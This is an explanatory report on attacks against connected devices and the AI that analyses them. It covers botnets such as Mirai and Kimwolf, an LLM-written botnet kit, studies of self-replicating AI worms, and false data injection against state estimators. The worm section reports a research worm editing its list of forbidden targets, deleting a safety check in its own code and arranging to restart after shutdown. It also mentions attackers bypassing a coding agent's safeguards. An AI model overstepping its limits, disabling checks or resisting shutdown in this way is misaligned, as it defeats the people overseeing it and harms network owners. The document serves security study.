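# AI and the security of connected devices: how attackers use and mislead it, how defenders use it, and what large datasets add

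## Connected devices, learning systems and the points where an attacker can get in

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that contain a small computer and a network connection, such as home cameras, routers, television boxes, electricity meters and the sensors on a factory line. Some of these devices only take measurements, while others also control equipment, as when a thermostat switches a boiler or a controller in a water plant opens a valve. Engineers use the term "sensor network" when software combines readings from many sensors to estimate the state of a physical system, such as the load on a power grid.

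These devices produce far more readings than people can look at, so operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse them. Models that learn from data can forecast demand, spot a failing pump, recognise a face at a door or flag suspicious traffic. An attacker can target either the devices or the models, and control of one often provides a way to attack the other.

### Why the devices are easy prey

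Every IoT device runs on firmware, the software that its maker builds in to operate the hardware. A few large companies write and update the core software of most laptops and phones, but IoT firmware comes from numerous manufacturers, many of which have neglected security.

Much of the evidence on what happens when attackers get in comes from Mirai, malware that hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history from internet-wide measurements, decoy devices and victims' logs. The most basic weakness it describes is the default password. A maker ships every unit of a product with the same login, and many devices accept logins from anywhere on the internet as soon as the owner plugs them in.

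Flaws in connected devices are hard to fix after sale. To update itself safely, a device has to check that the new firmware comes from its maker, overwrite the old version and roll back if something fails, all with little memory and a weak processor. Without automatic updates, the owner has to act, but usually doesn't know that anything is wrong, since a hijacked camera can go on showing its picture. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that there is no public record of who owns a device and no established way to reach that person. A device can also stay in use for years after its maker has stopped issuing fixes.

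Remote maintenance both exposed routers at Deutsche Telekom, the German telecoms company, to attack and helped the company fix them. In November 2016, a Mirai variant got in through a flaw in the system for managing customers' routers remotely and caused an outage. The company could also push updates to those routers automatically, so it patched them quickly, with little work for its customers.

### What a model learns from readings

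Take a cold store for vaccines, with a thermometer that reports every minute and a compressor that cools the room. A programmer could write a rule by hand: above 5 °C, start the compressor. Machine learning replaces part of that handwork with examples. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's outputs fit the examples as closely as possible. For labelled examples this amounts to

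$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one example (say, an hour of readings), $y_i$ is its label ("compressor healthy" or "compressor failing"), $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

After training, the model receives new readings without labels and returns a prediction, a step called inference. The task is classification if the prediction is one of a fixed set of categories, and regression if it is a quantity, such as the temperature an hour from now.

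Anomaly detection is useful when nobody has good examples of what it should catch. The model learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs too much. Suppose the cold store's normal readings average 4.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the simplest kind of detector raises an alarm beyond three standard deviations from that average. Anything between 2.5 and 5.5 °C then passes. An attacker who knows those limits can report a false 5.4 °C without setting off the alarm. An attacker who can feed in warm readings while the system is still learning can shift the limits. With a learned system, unlike the handwritten rule, controlling the data therefore gives an attacker control over part of the program.

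### From the thermometer to the compressor

A single reading, say 4.1 °C, passes through many hands before anything in the room changes.

A temperature reading starts at the probe, where a chip turns an electrical signal into a number. Someone in the room can warm the probe with a lamp, and every later step will then process the false number as normal. Next, the firmware adds a time stamp and sends the number. An attacker who has taken over the device can make it report any temperature. On the network, a person between the sensor and the server can alter, delay, replay or drop the message, unless encryption and authentication prevent it.

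The server stores the reading in a dataset with millions of others. An attacker can corrupt this dataset by breaking into the database or by sending it false readings from hijacked sensors for months. The model is later trained on the dataset, so the corruption affects the model too. An attacker can also target the labels, the training code or the finished parameters. Once the model is in use, an attacker can manipulate its live input so that it gives the wrong answer.

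A decision rule then turns the model's output into a command, for instance "start cooling if the forecast for the next hour exceeds 5 °C". An intruder may change that threshold. If a language model (an AI model trained on text) makes the decision, instructions hidden in its input may change the decision. The command goes to the actuator, the part that moves or switches something, in this case the compressor's motor. A forged command can start or stop the motor directly. The room then warms or cools, the thermometer measures the result, and the loop begins again, so one false reading can alter the true readings that follow it.

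An attacker who can send commands directly to the compressor, at the end of this path, doesn't need to fool a model. Tampering with sensors and data makes the most sense when the operator protects the actuator well but the sensors poorly. This is fairly common because sensors are cheap, numerous and often out of sight.

### Two meanings of "AI as an attack vector"

People use this phrase for two different things. In one, an attacker uses AI to help find a flaw in a router or write malware, and the target is an ordinary device with an ordinary weakness. A better password or a timely update would stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

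In the other kind of attack, AI is the target, and the attacker reaches it through devices and data. The attacker warms a temperature probe or puts a sticker on a road sign because a model will act on what the sensor picks up. A strong password doesn't prevent the sticker from misleading the model. An attacker can also combine both kinds of attack, using AI to hijack a set of cameras and then using the cameras to mislead a model.

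### Describing an attacker

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI itself, numbered AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

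Attacks on predictive AI can have three goals. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service. One kind, the energy-latency attack, feeds a model inputs that make it use unusual amounts of time and power, which is a particular problem for a battery-powered sensor. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the output that the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model, which for household meters could reveal someone's daily routine. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the restrictions that a developer has put on a model.

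Access comes down to what the attacker can touch. Vassilev and colleagues name six capabilities, and most of them correspond to a place on the cold store's path:

| Capability | What it would mean in the cold store |
|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing stored readings before the model learns from them |
| Model control | Changing the parameters, or sending harmful updates to a model that many devices train jointly |
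| Testing data control | Altering live readings while the model is in use |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker can alter readings but not the labels attached to them |
| Source code control | Changing the training program or a library it relies on |
| Query access | Sending inputs to the model and observing its answers |

Poisoning attacks tamper with training, and evasion attacks alter inputs during use. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, normally requires the attacker to control both training data and live data. The same sensor, such as a thermometer, often supplies both, because its readings are used first to train the model and later as inputs to the finished model. An attacker who hijacks one sensor may therefore be able to plant the backdoor and later trigger it.

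Attacks are classed by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and value the white-box assumption mainly for testing a system against the worst case. Connected devices blur these categories somewhat. If a camera stores its model in its firmware, an attacker can buy the same camera and take it apart, which isn't possible with a model that stays on a company's servers.

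Together, these terms describe a threat specifically enough to plan a defense. For example, an attacker who wants the cold store's alarm to stay silent, controls one thermometer and knows the alarm limits but not the training data is a gray-box attacker with testing data control and an integrity goal. A second thermometer from another maker, on a separate network, would be a sensible defense against that attacker but would do little against someone who can edit the database.

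The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional break-ins to older frameworks. This gap matters for devices because guessing a camera's password falls outside the taxonomy, even though it may give the attacker control of the data. Vassilev and colleagues also write that widely used machine learning algorithms lack formal security proofs comparable to those behind parts of modern cryptography, and that engineers adopt many protections because they appear to work.

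### What attackers managed without AI

Mirai did not use machine learning. An infected device picked internet addresses at random and checked each for an open remote login. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. It reported any success to a server, and a separate program then logged in, identified the victim's hardware and installed a matching copy. The new copy shut out rival malware, began its own search and waited for commands. A device that accepted exactly one of the 62 pairs would be breached in about one visit in six (10/62, or 16%), so repeated attempts by thousands of infected machines would probably succeed.

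Antonakakis and colleagues saw 834 devices scanning within the first minute of the Mirai outbreak on August 1, 2016, and 64,500 infections within 20 hours. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network that an operator commands remotely. It held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked at 600,000 in late November after a variant began to exploit a router flaw, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Its operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it can't serve users. One attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs's website reached 623 gigabits per second. Another hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. After Mirai's source code appeared on a hacker forum, rival operators built their own versions.

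Aisuru, a botnet active since 2024, is larger. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* put it at about 500,000 devices, after it had doubled in four weeks, while Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks* gives a range of one to four million. (A distributed denial of service, or DDoS, attack floods a target with traffic from many machines at once.) Cloudflare, which protects websites from these attacks, evidently has only a rough estimate of the botnet's size.

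Its offshoot Kimwolf used a new method to reach devices behind home routers, which normally block connections started from outside. Many owners rely on that protection. *Kimwolf v7*, an August 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the operators reached the local network by misusing residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through ordinary homes. There they found Android television boxes that had left the factory with a debugging interface switched on and no password. Unit 42 dates the move to television boxes to around August 2025, while KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Krebs's news site, places Kimwolf's start in October. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices by January 2026.

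The attacks have grown with the botnets. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs. Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* reports that it lasted 35 seconds and links it to Aisuru and Kimwolf. Cloudflare's reports for the first three quarters of 2026 include no higher peak.

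More devices explain only part of that growth. If all of Mirai's 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the 623-gigabit-per-second attack, each sent two or three megabits per second. At Aisuru's earlier peak of 29.7 terabits per second, each device would have sent about 7 megabits per second if the botnet had four million devices, or 59 if it had 500,000. Faster home connections are probably one reason. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of Mirai's infections, whereas by October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported, most of Aisuru's attack traffic came from devices on U.S. providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. That month Aisuru's operators began renting out infected devices as proxies, and experts told KrebsOnSecurity that the resulting glut of proxies helps companies collect web data for AI projects without being detected.

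On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. Cloudflare's half-year report (2026) implies that there were 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter. Its third-quarter report (2026) counted 805 in the second quarter, right after the operation, and 251 in the third, and suggested that the takedown may explain the drop. New botnets have kept appearing since the operation, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

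## How attackers use AI against connected devices

The operators of Mirai and Kimwolf didn't need AI to get into devices, but criminals already use language models to write malware, which can save them work. Malware with access to a model might also adapt to devices its author didn't plan for, though the evidence on malware that plans its own attacks comes mostly from laboratories.

### A botnet written with a language model

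In July 2026, Unit 42 described TuxBot v3 Evolution, a botnet kit whose developer used a language model to write much of the code. The researchers recovered the complete source code and compiled copies, so they could see what the developer was trying to build as well as what worked.

TuxBot's developer set out to rent attacks to customers. The bot, a program that runs on infected devices, receives orders from a central server, and a control panel limits how many attacks each customer can launch and how long they can last. An automated build system compiles the bot for 17 types of processor. Cameras, routers and television boxes contain many different chips, and a program compiled for one type won't run on another, so infecting all of these devices requires many versions. The files are small, and the version for ARM chips is about 1.2 megabytes.

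Unit 42 estimates that the kit is about 70% functional. All the core steps of an infection work. The bot scans for devices, guesses passwords, installs itself so that it survives a restart, contacts its server and floods a target on command. It guesses from 1,496 username and password pairs, compared with Mirai's 62. The developer took the 1,496 pairs from an existing collection.

Most of the code for breaking in through software flaws doesn't work. The developer wanted to attack more than 30 families of devices this way and built three systems to do it. The first contains 16 finished attack functions that no other part of the program calls. In the second, one component labels its files in a way that another component rejects. The third encrypts its attack code with one key, and the bot tries to decrypt it with a different one. Two simpler scanners do run, but one relies on a download server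 that is no longer active. The other looks for the kind of open Android debugging interface that Kimwolf exploited.

The control panel also offers more attack methods than the bot can carry out. It lists dozens, but the bot sends them all to six routines, one of which is an empty placeholder for mining cryptocurrency. A customer who orders a flood of web page requests gets a cruder flood of connection requests instead.

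The source code contains many traces of the model's work. The developer left the model's step-by-step reasoning in the comments, including remarks about what "the user" wants, and about 60 files begin with a warning that the code is only for education and authorized research. In the module that protects customers' passwords, the comments name a strong modern method but the code uses a weaker one, so anyone who read only the comments would miss the problem.

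Unit 42 traces most of the bugs to model output that nobody reviewed, but its own evidence doesn't fully support this. For instance, the encryption key didn't match because the developer changed one byte of it and forgot to update the tool that had encrypted the entries, a mistake programmers made long before language models. The bugs were also easy to fix. The researchers repaired several of the broken features with a few prompts to a language model. The operator may well have done the same, since six new samples appeared in April 2026 and the live control server identifies itself differently from the one in the recovered code.

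AI probably saved this developer a lot of time. Unit 42 thinks a single person could have built the kit, including encrypted communication, several backup channels and a purpose-built language for writing exploits. Still, the work wasn't quick, as the developer downloaded an existing attack toolkit in January 2025 and the first known sample of TuxBot appeared a year later. The developer also borrowed heavily from older botnets, including Mirai and Aisuru.

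The model did not supply testing, servers or victims. Unit 42 gives no count of infected devices, so there is no evidence yet that AI made TuxBot more successful than a botnet written by hand. TuxBot's main working method of breaking into devices is guessing passwords, which Mirai also did in 2016.

### Worms that plan for each target

TuxBot's developer used a model to write code before the attack, but attackers can also use a model during one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which then carried out 80 to 90% of the operations. People stepped in at only four to six critical points per campaign.

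Those attackers depended on a company that could close their accounts, and they still had to supervise the work. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, wanted to know whether malware could operate without such a company or human supervision. To find out, they built an AI worm, which is self-copying malware that uses a language model to decide how to enter each new machine.

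An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. In 2017, WannaCry disabled hundreds of thousands of systems, including many in Britain's National Health Service, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched months before. Once a machine's owner had installed the patch, WannaCry could not get in. An AI worm can probe a machine for likely weaknesses and try another approach if the first one fails. Patching one flaw may still leave it other ways in, such as a reused password or a badly configured service.

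An AI worm that runs on hijacked computers could change which targets are worth attacking. Skilled intruders can tailor an attack to one organization, but they are expensive, so they mostly go after valuable victims. Ordinary worms cost almost nothing per victim but reach only machines with the flaw they exploit. An AI worm would tailor its attacks at almost no cost per victim.

The Toronto worm uses an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run without an account. It fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size have less hacking knowledge than the largest ones, write faulty code and tend to repeat failed attempts. The researchers compensated with a harness, a program around the model that divides the work into stages, records failed attempts and looks up published information about vulnerabilities. They attribute much of the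 result to the harness. Many of the earlier evaluations that found such models too weak to be dangerous used simpler harnesses and tested the models on isolated puzzles.

Few connected devices could run a model that needs 80 gigabytes. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it tries to install the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices send their queries to that machine. A hijacked camera therefore adds no computing power, but it may reach machines that the attacker couldn't contact from outside the network.

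#### What happened in the test network

Guan and colleagues released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company. Most were servers and workstations. The IoT hosts included an internet camera and a smart home gateway. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and did not help the worm after releasing it.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts (70.0%) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The paper gives the share of the network under the worm's control as 73.8%, but that figure is the 23.1 hosts divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

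Individual attacks were unreliable. Only 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded, and in about two-thirds of the failures the model had found the right flaw and picked a suitable technique but then produced faulty code or commands. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different infected machine. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once with probability

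$$1 - (1 - 0.44)^3 \approx 0.82$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because whatever made the model fail once may make it fail again. That is probably why some hosts remained uncompromised for the whole week.

Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm received published information about these flaws while it was running, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For connected devices, which often go unpatched, this result may matter more than the overall spread, because an AI worm could start using a published flaw without its author adding new attack code.

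The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Defenders would have more time to notice it than they would an ordinary worm that replays a ready-made exploit and can spread as fast as the network allows.

#### What the experiment left out

Guan and colleagues deliberately made the network easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, none ran protective software, and every machine could reach every other. The experiment therefore measured how well the worm attacks a vulnerable machine it can reach. It provides little evidence about how the worm would find a few weak machines among many strong ones, or how long it would last if someone were looking for it.

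The main runs also simplified how the worm got computing power. All copies drew on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, so the worm never had to install its own model. The researchers tested that ability separately, on machines to which they had already given the worm administrator access. It installed a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence for a self-sustaining worm therefore combines two experiments, and neither showed a single worm breaking into a GPU machine, installing its model there and continuing with that model alone.

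The worm surprised its makers by doing several things nobody had instructed it to do. They had given it a list of addresses it must not attack, and several times it edited the list before attacking a machine on it. When a safety check stopped some of its copies from starting, it removed the check from its own code. In two runs it also arranged for a copy to restart if someone shut it down. The outer barriers held throughout because they ran on the host computers, which the worm could not reach.

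In one run, which the researchers left out of the results, they had accidentally packed a file with the test network's administrator passwords into the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. The researchers then shut the copies down but missed one, which still had the passwords and soon set off a second wave. Someone cleaning up after a real outbreak would also have difficulty finding every copy.

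### Running the model on the devices themselves

The Toronto worm would not work well in an ordinary home, because few people own a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether cheap devices could run the model without such a GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They base this on three main experiments, each testing a different part of the problem.

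#### Fifteen television boxes

For the first experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and connected them to one network. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Even when heavily compressed to four bits per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes, so it could not fit on one box.

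A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a set of numbers and passes the result to the next. The researchers split the model across the boxes, with two layers on each. The first box ran its layers and sent the result to the second, and so on until the last box produced one token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The process then started again for the next token.

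In this way the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or one every 2.6 seconds, which is about 0.17 seconds per box, including the time to pass the result on. Boxes in different homes would be slower, though perhaps not by much. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra 0.05 seconds, the speed would drop to about 0.30 tokens a second.

Zhou and Freeman point out that such a system would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. This is true of a whole population of copies, but a single copy on 15 boxes would be fragile, because the model stops if any box is missing. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all 15 would be online together only 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$). A practical version would need spare boxes that hold the same layers, and so more infected devices per copy.

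#### Unfamiliar hardware

The second experiment tested installation. A language model setup that works on one computer may fail on another because the processor, drivers or software libraries differ, and an ordinary program can follow only the installation steps its author foresaw. Zhou and Freeman gave the job to a model with 9 billion parameters, which got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. 量子位 identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and reports that it was installing Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on hardware ranging from a Mac to a small Jetson Nano board.

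An AI worm could also pass debugging notes from one generation to the next. 量子位 reports that the installation success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84% when a generation had notes from the previous one.

#### Eight emulated devices

In the third experiment, the researchers tested the whole cycle of finding a device, breaking into it, installing a model and moving on to the next. They used eight cloud machines running an Android emulator on a network cut off from the internet. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the fifth. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), no other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle.

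Zhou and Freeman made this task easier than a real attack. The emulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the results are an upper limit on what could be expected in the real world. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, since the devices were too small for it. 量子位 reports that it installed a model with 8 billion parameters on them instead. GLM-5.2 therefore did all the breaking in but never copied itself.

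The three experiments show that cheap devices can run a medium-sized model very slowly, a small model can handle most installations, and a large model can direct the spread. No single model did all of this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the study's acknowledgment of the gap: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Saxton then tried something similar on a much smaller scale. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that runs part of his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was a single evening's experiment with a tiny model, but Zhou and Freeman report a similar weakness in models of up to 30 billion parameters, which can complete many of the individual steps of replication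 but make mistakes when combining them.

#### The forecast for the end of 2026

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

If the forecast comes true, a small model will be able to match GLM-5.2's October result on this simplified test. To be a working replicator, the model would also have to run on the devices it infects, fast enough to be useful, and get into devices that nobody had left open for it. Zhou and Freeman write only that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

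### How fast such a worm could spread

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model needs about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.39} \approx 25{,}600 \text{ seconds} \approx 7.1 \text{ hours}$$

Breaking into an unfamiliar machine may take far more than 10,000 tokens. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. Assuming 200 requests with 500-token answers, the television boxes would need about three days to generate the 100,000 tokens. The actual time would be longer, because the model must also process its instructions and the output of its commands.

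Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a replicator on cheap devices. With a constant doubling time $T$, the number of infections after time $t$ is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. One infection becomes a million after $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 19.9$ doublings. If each doubling takes three days, that is about 60 days. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling time:

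| Assumed doubling time | Time from one infection to a million |
|---|---|
| 3.2 hours (Mirai's average over its first 20 hours) | 2.6 days |
| 1 day | 20 days |
| 3 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 140 days |

Mirai would thus leave such a worm far behind, although it never reached a million devices.

There is good reason to doubt that an AI worm would keep doubling at a steady rate. In the Toronto experiment, the number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as only the difficult hosts remained. This may be partly because all copies of the worm shared a fixed pool of GPUs. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show what would happen on the internet. Still, the 60 days only illustrate how doubling works, since nobody has measured such growth.

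A worm whose model occupies 15 boxes also has to capture 15 more before it has a second working copy of the model, which would take 45 days at three days per box. It could greatly shorten this by reusing whatever worked on the first box, especially if the others are the same product. But it would then behave much like an ordinary worm, and its model would matter only when it encountered something new.

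Cleanup would slow the growth as well. With a doubling time of three days, each infected device causes about 0.23 new infections a day ($\ln 2 / 3$). If devices stay infected for less than 4.3 days on average, the worm loses them faster than it gains them and dies out. Attentive administrators might clean company computers that quickly, but television boxes in living rooms would almost certainly stay infected for longer.

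Kimwolf's roughly two million devices could form about 133,000 groups of 15. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group, they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. 量子位 gives a higher figure of 80,000, which doesn't follow from that speed, and compares it to the output of 40 H100s, a type of GPU common in data centers. At the same rate per GPU, 52,000 tokens a second would equal the output of about 26 H100s. An attacker who mainly wanted computing power would do far better to rent or steal a few dozen GPUs, so using the devices makes sense only for someone who cares more about surviving a shutdown than about speed.

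### Do the tests resemble real networks?

Several experts think Anthropic overstated its results. The Dispute Index reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the experiments and said the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the study more favorably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) pointed out that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

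Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, since GLM-5.2 stayed on its server. The objection about hacking is weaker, because Kimwolf spread through real television boxes using the same weakness as in the test, an open port without a login. The test was therefore fairly realistic for this kind of product, but its network layout was less so. The eight emulated devices shared one network, while most real boxes sit alone or in pairs behind a home router. Kimwolf's operators needed residential proxy services to get past those routers, and no one has shown that a small model could find a way past them by itself.

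An earlier study by the research group Palisade, in May 2026, drew similar criticism. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the environments in such tests to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Guan and colleagues concede much the same about their own network. They argue that the basic finding still holds, because a worm that can reason, copy itself and steal computing power has now been built, and better models will make it more reliable. That is a fair argument about how the threat may develop, but it doesn't establish how likely such a worm would be to get through a company's defenses today.

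Other sceptics point to the size of the models. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say that a worm would have to move hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network, which would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* and Anthropic's study both appeared later and used smaller models, which changes the numbers considerably. The following times assume a connection of 100 megabits per second:

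| What the worm copies | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| TuxBot's program for ARM chips | 1.2 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| A model with 8 billion parameters at four bits each | 4 gigabytes | about 5 minutes |
| A very large model | 300 gigabytes | about 6.7 hours |

A four-gigabyte transfer, about the size of a downloaded film, should stand out on a factory network, where a sensor normally sends a few kilobytes at a time. It probably wouldn't stand out in a home, where nobody watches the traffic and a television box streams films every evening. Zhou and Freeman also note that a worm could download the model from a public website instead of carrying it, and such a download might look ordinary.

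The size barrier will probably keep shrinking. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there. It also argues that today's barriers could fall because small open-weight models are improving quickly, and a capable AI system might lower the hardware requirements itself, for example by substituting another model.

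Guan and colleagues deliberately built the Toronto worm without stealth, and they found recognizable patterns in its behavior, such as regular contact with unusual ports and the reuse of the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Defenders could look for these patterns today. However, the researchers warn that a criminal could use the same kind of model to erase logs and imitate normal traffic. They didn't test this, so how well it would work is unknown.

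Language models may add little to attacks on the weakest devices. A fixed program can take over two million similar boxes with the same open interface, and it does so faster and with less traffic than a language model would. A model would help more on a mixed network, such as a hospital's or a factory's, where cameras, old servers and industrial sensors have different weaknesses and no single exploit works on most of them. Such networks are also more likely to have someone monitoring them and a GPU that a worm could take over.

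## Falsified sensor readings

Botnets and AI worms have to run their own code on a device, but an attacker who only wants a system to make a wrong decision can often just feed it false measurements. The software then works as designed and still gets the wrong answer. If a tampered thermometer reports 26 °C in a room at 20 °C, the heating controller will correctly switch off the heat. When an attacker replaces true readings with chosen false ones, engineers call it false data injection.

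Sensors also break on their own, so large sensor networks compare readings and discard those that don't fit. Engineers designed this check for accidental faults, and an attacker who understands it can get past it.

### How software finds a bad reading

Operators of an electricity grid can't measure everything. Software in the control center therefore estimates the grid's state, such as the voltages at its junctions, from the readings of many meters. In the simplest version, the relation between readings and state is linear:

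$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown quantities that make up the state, and $e$ contains the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ describes what each meter would show for any given state. There are usually more readings than unknowns, so no state fits all of them exactly, and the software picks the one that fits best:

$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

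This is the weighted least-squares estimate, in which $W$ gives accurate meters more influence. The software then calculates what the meters should have shown, $H\hat{x}$, and subtracts this from what they did show. The difference, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the residual. A large residual means that the readings contradict each other, so the software raises an alarm when

$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

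where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

A simple example is a room with three equally accurate thermometers. The only unknown is the room's temperature, $H$ is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Tampering | Readings (°C) | Estimate (°C) | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.02 |
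| First raised by 6 | 26.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 22.0 | 25.22 |
| First two raised by 6 | 26.1, 25.9, 20.0 | 24.0 | 24.02 |
| All three raised by 6 | 26.1, 25.9, 26.0 | 26.0 | 0.02 |

If the thermometers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, a threshold of about 0.06 for the sum of squares gives false alarms 5% of the time. Raising the readings of one or two thermometers by 6 °C makes the sum about 400 times the threshold. But raising all three readings by 6 °C leaves the sum at 0.02, so the software accepts a temperature that is 6 °C too high.

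The attack on two thermometers can still succeed even though its large residual sets off an alarm. After an alarm, many systems discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate. Here they would discard the reading from the third thermometer, the only correct one. The other two both read 26.0, so the alarm stops.

An attacker who controls a single thermometer can hide only a small error. Raising the third reading by 0.24 °C stays just under the detection threshold but moves the estimate by only 0.08 °C.

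### Why a consistent change leaves no trace

The thermometer result is a case of a general rule that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved for power grids. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by some amount $c$, and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

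and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The two $Hc$ terms cancel, so the residual is exactly what it was before the attack. The attack changes the readings just as a real change of $c$ in the state would. Lowering the threshold therefore only produces more false alarms.

In the thermometer example, the attacker has to change every reading. In larger systems, an attacker can usually change a much smaller share, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. For example, suppose a water main carries 10 liters a second and splits into two branches carrying 6 and 4, with a meter on each of the three pipes. To make the first branch seem to carry 8, an attacker raises that meter's reading to 8 and the main's to 12. The readings still add up, because the second branch's unchanged reading of 4 accounts for the rest of the 12.

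In the extended version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested the attack on simulated grids. The largest had 1,122 meters, and changing 10 of them was usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state. An attacker can't always choose which meters to control, but anyone who controls more than $m - n$ meters can construct some undetectable change.

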